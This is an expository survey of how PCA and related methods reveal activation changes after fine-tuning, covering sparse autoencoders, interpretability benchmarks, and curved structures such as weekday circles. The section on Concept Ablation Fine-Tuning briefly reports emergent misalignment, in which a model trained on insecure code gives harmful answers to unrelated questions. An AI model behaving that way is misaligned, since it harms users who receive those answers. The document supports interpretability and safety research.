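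The SAEs in this study first subtract a learned vector from each activation. In practice such vectors often lie near the average activation, so subtracting them removes much of the component that activations share. The gap between the raw cosine of 0.960 and the SAE cosine of 0.557 therefore reflects both this subtraction and the conversion to sparse features. Computing the ordinary cosine after subtracting the base model's mean would help separate the two effects. The input-dependent part of the activations could have changed a lot despite the high raw similarities, but the lower SAE similarities do not prove that it did.

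### Which directions the differences take

The same study applied PCA to the activation differences. It fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 1,152 dimensions and 26 layers, separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school arithmetic (GSM8K), responding to harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Each model was trained on 2,000 examples and tested on 100, except the tool-calling model, which was trained on 50 and tested on 13. The table gives the results at the end of training. "First component" is the share of the variance in the differences that the first principal component explains.

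| Task | Layer | Activation cosine | SAE cosine | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 78.7% |
| MultiNLI | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 32.6% |
| GSM8K | 7 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 68.0% |
| GSM8K | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 89.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 | 20.3% |
| Tool calling | 7 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 74.8% |
| Tool calling | 22 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 17.7% |

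(The paper's introduction gives somewhat different SAE figures, such as 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22. The values here come from its results tables.)

In all four tasks, one direction dominates the differences at layer 7, while those at layer 22 are spread across more directions. The paper interprets this as a broad, low-dimensional shift in early layers followed by more varied changes later. This interpretation is reasonable because later layers receive the changes from all the earlier ones and add their own. It is also consistent with the lower cosines at layer 22.

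But a few unusual tokens could also produce a dominant component. Suppose the differences for most tokens have a total variance of 1, spread over many directions, and 1% of tokens also move by 20 along one fixed direction. This adds a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 400, or about 4, so the fixed direction accounts for about 80% of the total. The first token of each text is an obvious candidate for such an effect because its activation vector is unusually long. Repeating the PCA without first tokens would show whether the 78.7% reflects a change across tokens from training or only a change at the first position.

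To interpret the directions, the study shifted the base model's activations by one standard deviation along each difference component and counted the SAE features that switched on or off. It then examined the components that caused unusually many switches and used a language model to sort the most affected features into seven categories. Code-related features formed the largest category at layer 22 for MultiNLI (40%) and GSM8K (25%), although neither task involves programming. The study takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated abilities.

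These percentages are based on very few features. Four of the 10 features for MultiNLI and five of the 20 for GSM8K were code features. The category for unrelated side effects also partly reflects the language model's instructions, which were to use it whenever a feature seemed unrelated to any ability of an assistant.

The study's most distinctive claim is that safety training concentrates its changes in early layers. For WildJailbreak it counted 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3, while the other tasks had ratios of 1 or less. However, the analysis lists the ten most affected features for each unusual component, so these counts reflect only three components at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Moving one component across the selection threshold would change the ratio considerably. The cosines in the table show the opposite pattern, with larger changes at layer 22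 for WildJailbreak, as for the other tasks.

### The average difference

The study of Gemma 3 centred the activation differences before running PCA, so its components leave out the mean shift Δ. For example, if Δ has length 3 and the differences have a total variance of 1 around it, Δ accounts for 90% of the average squared movement. A component that explains 78.7% of the variance would then account for less than 8% of that movement.

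In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They used text unrelated to that subject and averaged the activation differences over the first few tokens. When they added this average to the model's activations as a steering vector, the model produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content. They found this in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

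Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset seems to push a model towards the dataset's subject even on unrelated input. Because the push is similar for every text, it appears in the average difference, Δ. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the effect largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. A large Δ may therefore be characteristic of narrow training, and a more varied training set could leave more of its effect in the components.

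The two results are compatible because they concern separate parts of the same change in activations. Reporting |Δ|² alongside the total variance of the differences would show how much of the change a centred PCA can describe. The choice of tokens to average over would also matter. A shift that is strong in the first few tokens and weak afterwards would barely affect the average over a long text, and PCA on all the tokens could return it as a component instead.

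### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

Components of the difference can also help control what a model learns. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The usual remedy is to change the training data, but Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning instead removes selected directions from the activations during training.

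In this method, researchers first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and collect the activation differences between the original and fine-tuned versions. PCA on these differences gives a list of candidate directions. The researchers then read the texts with the highest and lowest scores on each component and decide whether the component corresponds to an unwanted concept. They can't decide this from variance alone, because a component that explains a large share of the variance may correspond to the skill the training is meant to teach.

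Training then restarts from the original model, with directional ablation at the chosen layers, h′ = (I − BBᵀ)h, where the columns of B span the unwanted directions. If g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to h′, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to h is (I − BBᵀ)g, which has no component along those directions. Earlier layers therefore get no training signal through this point to produce activations along the unwanted directions, and the layers that receive h′ can't use those directions to reduce the loss. The model has to learn the task some other way. After training, it runs without the ablation.

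This differs from the rotation penalty, which protects the leading directions of the weights whatever their function. It also differs from ablating a finished model, where the weights may already depend on the direction. But blocking the gradient does not keep the activations fixed. The weights of earlier layers still change for other reasons, and their output along B may change with them. If the ablation covers only some layers, the model can also learn to use the same direction in the other layers. Measuring the scores along B in the finished model, without the ablation, would show whether either happened.

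Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment and on two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue predicted the right answer during training. In the misalignment experiments, the method reduced harmful answers about tenfold without lowering performance on the training task. Removing the selected directions changed what the model learned, which is stronger evidence that they matter than the share of variance they explain.

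The study also took directions from SAEs as an alternative to principal components. Using an SAE doesn't require describing the whole difference first, and each of its features may already have a readable meaning, but someone must have trained one for that model and layer. PCA requires only the two versions of the model and some text, but one of its perpendicular components may combine an unwanted concept with something the task requires, and ablating it would remove both.

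## Whether high variance means importance

Studies that track change with PCA usually depend on an unstated empirical assumption that a network relies mainly on the directions in which its activations vary most. PCA keeps those directions by definition, so if the assumption is true, a change in the top components is a change that matters.

A single unit in the next layer shows what the argument leaves out. Suppose the unit computes w·x from a centred activation x, and the principal components u_i have eigenvalues λ_i. Because scores on different components are uncorrelated, the variance of the unit's output is

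Var(w·x) = Σ λ_i (w·u_i)²

Each component adds its variance times the square of its weight to the variance of the unit's output. If two components have variances of 100 and 1 and weights of 0.1 and 1, each adds 1 to the output variance, although the first explains 99% of the variance in the activations. PCA finds the variances λ_i but does not use the weights. The argument therefore assumes that the weights do not offset the differences in variance.

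### A network that computes two features equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) built an example in which the weights do offset them. They trained a four-layer MLP on inputs of 32 binary numbers to give two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer copies one of the inputs. The hard answer is "yes" if an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. After training, the network gave both answers correctly on all held-out inputs.

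The study examined the last layer before the output, where a linear function is enough to compute each answer from the activations. It used linear regression to predict the activations from the value of each feature and calculated how much of the total variance this explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists. On the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and both values of the hard feature appear in each cluster.

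Interventions show that the network uses both features, although the plot suggests that it computes only the easy one. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations predicted for its two values and added or subtracted multiples of this vector. They could flip the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing the other answer. Only extremely large edits along the hard direction changed the other answer, and smaller ones were enough to flip the hard answer. This fits the formula above. If the network is equally confident in both answers, a direction with a tenth of the variance needs weights about 3.2 times as large (√10).

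They also rebuilt the activations from only the leading components. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy answer, but accuracy on the hard answer stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard feature into later components. Dropping the leading components instead preserved the hard answer better than the easy one.

The way variance changes during training is a more direct problem for before-and-after comparisons. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance explained by that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. PCA plots from before and after this period would mostly show the easy feature's two clusters moving apart, even though the network was learning the hard feature.

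### Why the easier feature takes more variance

Lampinen and colleagues identified two causes, one of which is learning order. Features that a network learns first tend to take up more variance, and networks usually learn simple features first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more.

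The other cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of X and Y is true, as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods use different intermediate results and discard different information, so no linear map converts one representation exactly into the other. By contrast, all the natural ways to represent a copied input are linearly equivalent. The activity behind a nonlinear feature can therefore spread over many dimensions, and only some of it varies with the final answer.

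To count all of this activity, the study repeated the regression with a separate label for each of the 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished and in some cases reversed slightly. Both causes were therefore needed to explain the gap.

Other properties unrelated to a feature's role also affected its variance. Features present in 10% of the training data accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, the earlier answers generally accounted for more variance near the output. So did features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject.

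Which features are over-represented can depend on the network's architecture and training, so analysts cannot correct for these biases by assuming that simple features always are. When image networks had to classify an object's colour, texture and shape, those without residual connections favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn. Residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running sum, favoured shape, even though colour was also the easiest for them to learn. One common training algorithm produced a slight bias towards the hard feature when used with dropout, which randomly silences units during training.

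Two networks that learn the same features in opposite orders end up with different activations, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning comes last, so a complex skill it adds may take up little variance. These small networks do not show how strong the effect is in a large language model.

The same biases distort comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which compares two networks by the distances between their activations for each pair of inputs. A network trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another. Linear CKA would show the same pattern because it is insensitive to minor axes.

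Variance does affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished activations to predict a label that depended equally on the easy and hard features. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A high-variance direction may therefore influence further training even if it matters no more than others to what the network already does.

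### Units with very large values

Variance can also be misleading because units differ greatly in scale. In many transformer language models, a few units in the residual stream, known as outlier dimensions, take values many times larger than the rest. Centring removes a large value only if it is the same for every token, but these values often differ between tokens, especially between the first position of a text and later ones.

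Suppose 4,095 units have a variance of 1 and one unit has a standard deviation of 50, with no correlations between them. That unit has a variance of 2,500, which is 38% of the total. The first principal component is that unit's axis, and the participation ratio is 7 instead of 4,096. If a change to the network halved this unit's values, the total variance would fall by 28% even if every other unit stayed the same.

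Standardising divides each unit's centred activations by their standard deviation, so every unit has a variance of 1. Suppose two units have variances of 100 and 1 and a covariance of 4, which gives a correlation of 0.4. The first component of the raw activations lies 2° from the axis of the larger unit and explains 99% of the variance. After standardising, the first component lies at 45° and explains 70% of the variance, which reflects the correlation between the units.

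Standardising amplifies units that barely vary, including any noise in them. It also depends on the choice of axes, although no operation in the residual stream singles those axes out, and it cannot isolate an outlier direction that is spread over many units. Both network states must be divided by the same standard deviations, because using each state's own values would hide any rescaling of individual units.

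Whitening goes further. It applies the same rescaling by C^(−1/2) as LEACE, so the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. PCA on these activations is pointless because every eigenvalue is 1, but whitening is still useful for comparing two states. If the analyst whitens both with the covariance matrix C from before the change, the first component of the after state is the direction in which the variance has grown by the largest factor. The symmetric form of generalised contrastive PCA finds the same direction.

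Whitening is very sensitive to noise because it scales up low-variance directions, multiplying one with variance 0.01 by 10. With fewer inputs than dimensions, C also has no inverse. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on the constant.

An outlier unit with large variance may still be important to the network, because normalisation makes one very large value in the residual stream shrink all the others. In the example above, if the outlier has a value of 50 and the other units have values of about 1, setting the outlier to zero would increase the others by about 27% after normalisation. Standardising and whitening change how prominent a unit is in the analysis, but they don't show how the network uses it.

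### When the leading components are enough

In some networks, the top components do contain the information needed for the task. Kitouni and colleagues tested this in networks that predicted properties of atomic nuclei. They rebuilt a layer's activations from the first k components, ran the remaining layers on the result, and measured the error in the predicted binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the performance. They argue that if the components were meaningless, the reduced activations should have led to much worse predictions.

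Two-component maps show more specifically how the network uses the leading directions. To make one, researchers take a grid of points in the plane of two components, convert each point into a full vector, feed it to the network and record the output. For the vectors that represent proton numbers, the predicted binding energy rises steadily along the first component. This matches a standard formula for binding energy, whose largest term grows with the number of particles.

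Kitouni and colleagues also describe a network that adds numbers on a clock face, where the count returns to zero after the last number. Its number vectors lie on a circle in the first two components, and this plane, which has the most variance, contains the whole calculation. The network averages the two vectors and chooses its answer by which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. With five numbers spaced 72° apart, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 108°. Averaging 4 with itself gives 288°, directly across the centre. Both sums equal 3 on this clock, since 4 + 4 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 3.

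These tasks suit PCA because binding energy is a smooth quantity with one dominant trend, and clock addition is a single rule that fits into a plane. For a linear output with weight vector w, dropping all components after the k-th causes an average squared error of Σ_{i>k} λ_i (w·u_i)², where u_i is the direction of the i-th component and λ_i is its variance. This error is small if no dropped component has a weight large enough to offset its low variance.

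Average performance can also hide the loss of a whole computation. Suppose a network gives ten yes-or-no answers and the top components contain everything needed for nine of them. If the tenth answer fell to chance, the reconstructed activations would still give an average accuracy of 95%. Researchers should therefore measure each answer separately and include inputs unlike those used to fit the components. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a transformer whose attention computations were simplified to use only leading components remained accurate on familiar data but failed on harder test sets.

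### Benchmarks against other methods

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares PCA with methods that choose directions in other ways, testing whether each can separate facts about the same thing inside Llama2-7B. For example, as the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researchers replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part represents only the continent, the answer should change to "Asia", but a question about the language of Paris should still get "French". Each method's score is the average of its success rates for changing the target fact and preserving the others.

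PCA scored 39.5% on new entities and 39.1% on new sentence patterns, slightly worse than replacing the whole activation (40.5% and 39.5%). SAEs scored 48.6% and 46.8%. The best method, which trained directions to change one fact and preserve the others, scored 60.1% and 65.6%.

In *RAVEL*, a trained classifier chose the principal components and could choose ones with low variance. The low scores are therefore evidence that principal components mix several facts together, but they do not show whether the leading components matter more than the others.

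*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the first component directly. For each of 500 concepts, the study fitted PCA to texts that contained the concept and used the first component to detect the concept in other texts and to steer the model towards it. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models.

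| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA was the worst of these methods at detection. One likely reason is that the study centred the texts with the concept on their own mean, which removes whatever they all have in common. However, Wu and colleagues found that including texts without the concept made no significant difference, so centring does not fully explain the result. The direction of greatest variance among texts about a concept probably reflects other differences between them.

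PCA was slightly better than the linear probe at steering, although the probe was far better at detection. High probe accuracy is therefore no better proof than high variance that a direction influences the model's behavior.

How researchers choose a feature can also affect its score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the poor *AxBench* results for SAEs. They selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. Their study concerns SAEs, but the choice of component may also have affected the *AxBench* result for PCA. The benchmark used only the first principal component, and a later one might have worked better.

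PCA did better in a benchmark that allowed this kind of choice. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could find specific variables in a model's computation. In multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy), the variables were the position of the correct answer and the letter the model should output. In addition problems, the variable was whether to carry a one. The researchers swapped the relevant part of an activation between two inputs and counted how often the model's output changed as expected. For units, principal components and SAE features, a trained mask selected which ones to swap. Distributed alignment search instead trains new directions to produce the expected change.

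The table gives the percentage of successful swaps, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | Trained directions | Units | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) |
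| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) |
| Carry the one, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) |
| Carry the one, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) |

PCA beat SAEs on every science-question variable and did about as well as they did on addition. But it rarely beat the original units, and on the carry variable in Llama-3.1 its average was ten points lower than theirs. If high-variance directions generally matched the variables that a model computes with, switching from units to principal components should have helped more.

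Newer methods have improved on these results by not being limited to one set of straight axes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on an open competition based on *MIB*, in which methods trained with nonlinear functions did substantially better at finding variables. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tested a method that fits separate directions in different regions of activation space. It beat SAEs by up to 15 points on another set of multiple-choice questions, and it also beat PCA on Gemma.

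### Testing whether a component matters

A model may not use a pattern that is visible in its activations. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz et al., 2026) studied language models that feed hidden states back into themselves instead of writing out their reasoning. In one such model, Coconut, earlier researchers had found patterns that looked like a search through several possible paths. The same patterns appeared in a control model without this feedback. Removing the fed-back states from Coconut lowered its accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the path-finding task, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic.

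For a principal component, the most informative test is to swap its score between two states and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Let h be an activation before the change, h′ the activation for the same input and token after it, and u the component. The analyst runs the original network but replaces h with

h + uuᵀ(h′ − h)

This gives the original network the after score along u. If its output moves towards that of the changed network, the shift along u can produce at least part of the change in behaviour. The reverse swap restores the old score in the changed network. If the new behaviour weakens, it depended on the shift along u. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for circuits. A part is causally sufficient if it can reproduce a behaviour alone, and causally necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour.

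With a fine-tuned model, it is important to swap scores in both directions because the later weights have changed too. The original network may be unable to use a new signal that the fine-tuned one relies on. A swapped score can also be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation, so the edited activations need the same checks for disruption as in an ablation.

Swapping a component's scores between two random inputs typically changes the score by √(2λ), where λ is the component's variance. This is 14.1 for a variance of 100 and 1.4 for a variance of 1. Larger edits tend to have larger effects, so high-variance components have an advantage in this test. The analyst should therefore compare the swap with edits of equal length along other directions in which the activations naturally vary. If the swap has no more effect than these edits, the component's apparent importance may come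 only from the size of the edit. The analyst should also check that the output changes in the expected way, because a general loss of accuracy could just mean that the edit disrupted the network.

Testing every component this way would be slow, but gradients can help narrow down which ones to test. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If g varies little between inputs, λ_i(g·u_i)² estimates how much component i contributes to the output's variance. This is the formula from the start of the section with g in place of the fixed weights w. Ranking components by this product instead of by λ_i alone can put a low-variance component at the top. The estimate holds only for small changes, so the top-ranked components still need the swap test.

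## Curved and sparse structure that linear methods miss

The tests so far treat a network's information as lying along directions that one can measure, swap or remove. Networks may also store information in the shape of a cloud of activations, such as a ring, or along many more directions than PCA can return. Either kind of structure can change without changing the principal components or their variances.

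### What "limited to linear structure" means

PCA uses only the mean μ and the covariance matrix C of the activations. Two clouds of activations with the same μ and C therefore have the same components, explained variance and participation ratio, even if their shapes differ. PCA also describes every cloud by a flat space, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that runs through μ along the retained components.

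Suppose the activations of a two-unit layer form a round Gaussian cloud, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each unit. A change to the network then moves every activation directly towards or away from the origin to a distance of √2, which turns the cloud into a ring. A point on the ring at angle θ has coordinates (√2·cos θ, √2·sin θ). Both cos²θ and sin²θ average 1/2 over the ring, so each unit still has variance 1. The two units are also still uncorrelated. The mean and covariance are therefore unchanged, so PCA does not detect the change.

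The change could still matter to the network. Before it, 39% of the activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and afterwards none do, so anything in later layers that responds only near the centre would stop responding. The two units, which are independent in the Gaussian cloud, also become dependent on the ring, where a value of 0 in the first means that the second is √2 or −√2. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. By that definition, the change has replaced two one-dimensional features with one two-dimensional feature.

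Measures that pair each activation with its successor do register the ring. If r is an activation's original distance from the origin, its average is √(π/2), and

X_cᵀX′_c / n = (√2/2)·√(π/2)·I = (√π/2)·I

Putting this into the formula for linear CKA gives π/4, or about 0.79. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.23. PCA on the activation differences gives a variance of 0.23 in every direction, so it shows movement but no leading direction. All three measures require the two states to have processed the same texts.

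A scatter plot of both scores would also show the ring, because the two components span the whole space here. In a layer with 4096 dimensions, the ring might lie in the plane of the 40th and 41st components, and there would be no reason to plot those two based on the eigenvalues.

Linear methods also fit only flat subspaces, so a curve can fill many linear dimensions. As t goes from 0° to 360°, the point (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) traces a closed curve. The single number t fixes the point's position, but four components share the variance equally, so the participation ratio is 4.

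### Seven days on a circle

Now suppose a model places the days of the week at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero.

| Day | Angle | Horizontal score | Vertical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
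| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

An ablation that sets the vertical score to zero merges Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday, leaving only Monday with its own position. If all days are equally common, the best possible decoder then names the right day only four times in seven.

Removing the horizontal score instead leaves all seven days distinct. The closest pairs, such as Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 for neighbours on the full circle. Yet both ablations remove half the variance, lower the participation ratio from 2 to 1 and lower linear CKA from 1 to 0.71. To predict which days merge, the analyst has to know the direction of the removed axis relative to the days. PCA does not help, because the two eigenvalues are equal, which makes its choice of axes in the plane arbitrary.

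A change can also move every day one step around the circle, so that Monday takes Tuesday's place and so on. The model might then get every question about dates wrong by a day. But the mean and covariance stay the same, the principal angles are zero, and CKA is 1 because the change is a rotation. Each activation moves by 0.87, but the seven movements point in different directions and cancel, so the mean shift is zero. PCA on the differences again finds a round cloud. Identifying the change requires looking at the differences day by day.

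### Circles, helices and other curves in language models

Engels and colleagues found such circles in language models using sparse autoencoders. They grouped dictionary elements that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each appeared in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

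The circle usually lay in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which set the circle's size, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. Someone who plotted only the first two components could have missed the circle. Engels and colleagues also stress that these features are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional space, although representing it takes more than one direction.

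To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a circle within them. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. It usually worked better than swapping all five components, but that comparison favours the circle. The component swap left the rest of the activation in place, which could still carry information about the original day.

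GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it. Even a strong model may not use its circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study of Llama, *Arithmetic in the wild*, as evidence that models can represent cyclic concepts in a circle without using it for the computation.

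Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a helix for numbers, which needs at least three components because it combines a circle with a steady trend. Engels and colleagues review earlier work reporting that the vectors GPT-2 learns for token positions also form a helix. They also mention a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 that did not affect the model's output. Ordered data can produce curves like this without any underlying cyclic or bent structure, so each case needs its own causal test.

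*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although its input consists of tokens. It represents this count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads twist curves like this one to estimate how much room remains, and the model later arranges these estimates so that a flat boundary can separate breaking the line from continuing it. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account with interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the counting.

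Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) report the clearest example of a continuous quantity represented as a curve in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched that distribution. In a PCA of the activations, varying the mean from 300 to 700 traced one curve, and varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 traced another at right angles to it.

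Here a change of context moves the activations along a path. When the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened first and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. Comparing only the two settled states would show the change in mean but miss the uncertain phase in between.

PCA was useful in all of this work because it often found the flat space that contains the curve. It did so partly because of the prompts, since the day accounts for much of the variance when only the day varies between prompts.

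### Steering along the curve

A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. On the weekday circle, the point halfway between Tuesday and Friday is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. Ordinary steering moves an activation to a point like this when it adds half of the mean difference between the two days.

Sarfati and colleagues steered their model from a mean of 300 towards 700 and looked at its predictions as the mean passed 500. The predicted distribution became much too wide when they steered along a straight line, but its spread stayed close to 100 when they followed a smooth curve through the average activations for each mean. The mean and spread also interact. When both changed, adding a shift along the mean curve to a shift along the spread curve did not give the right activation.

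Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the same comparison on four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, such as adding days to a weekday or years to an age. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's average output probabilities. The table shows the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve, and how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering (lower is better).

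| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved the prediction through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. In a small video model of a car in a valley, the straight path produced blurred or ambiguously placed cars before a sudden jump to the end position.

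The low straight-line correlations also show how strongly these curves bend. For seven evenly spaced points on a perfect circle, straight distances and distances along the circle have a correlation of 0.99. The measured 0.89 for weekdays suggests that the real loop is uneven or bends out of its plane, which a two-component plot would tend to hide.

Wurgaft and colleagues then worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce natural outputs at every step. The paths they found followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, both for weekdays (R² of 0.77 against 0.42) and for ages (0.47 against 0.24), though the fit for ages was weaker. They searched only within the first 32 components, so they could not have found equally good paths elsewhere. They also intervened at layer 28 of 32, where activations are already close to becoming outputs, so some correspondence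 between the two curves is expected.

### Whether anything lies between the days

A fitted curve includes points between Monday and Tuesday, but the model may never produce activations there. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" push the activation slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this and concluded that the circle consists of seven separate states.

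The researchers first repeated the steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output changed in steps, barely changing near each day and changing rapidly in between. Small pushes to the activation also had the least effect at the angles of the seven days, whether on the circle, inside it or outside it. These insensitive regions are the "spokes" of the title. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to lie in such regions, but Gupta and colleagues caution that the link is not fully understood and that part of the pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names.

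Their experiment on clock times is easier to interpret. They ran PCA on activations for sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days of the week. The first component captured the time and the next two captured the day, with very little overlap. In the plane of the two day components, changing the clock time shifted activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

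Steering halfway to the next day along the weekday circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day in a direction that a plot of the circle leaves out.

An average can also fall between two days even when no activation does. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most activations stayed near the spoke of one day or the other and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. The mean of the two groups falls in the gap between the spokes. An analyst who compared only the means before and after such a change would report a movement around the circle that no single activation had made.

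The evidence against continuity comes from weekdays, which are a discrete concept. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work, and the curves for the mean and spread of a distribution may well behave differently from weekdays.

### More features than dimensions

Sparse structure causes a different difficulty. If the superposition hypothesis holds, PCA has too few components to give every feature its own. What it returns instead follows from the covariance. If an activation is the sum of its active features, and each feature i has a direction v_i of length 1 and is independently active, at strength 1, in a fraction p of inputs, then

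C = p(1 − p) Σ v_i v_iᵀ

If three features in two dimensions have directions 120° apart and each is active in 10% of inputs, the outer products of their unit direction vectors sum to 1.5 times the identity matrix. Every direction therefore has a variance of 0.135, so PCA can return any pair of perpendicular axes, and at most one of them can match a feature.

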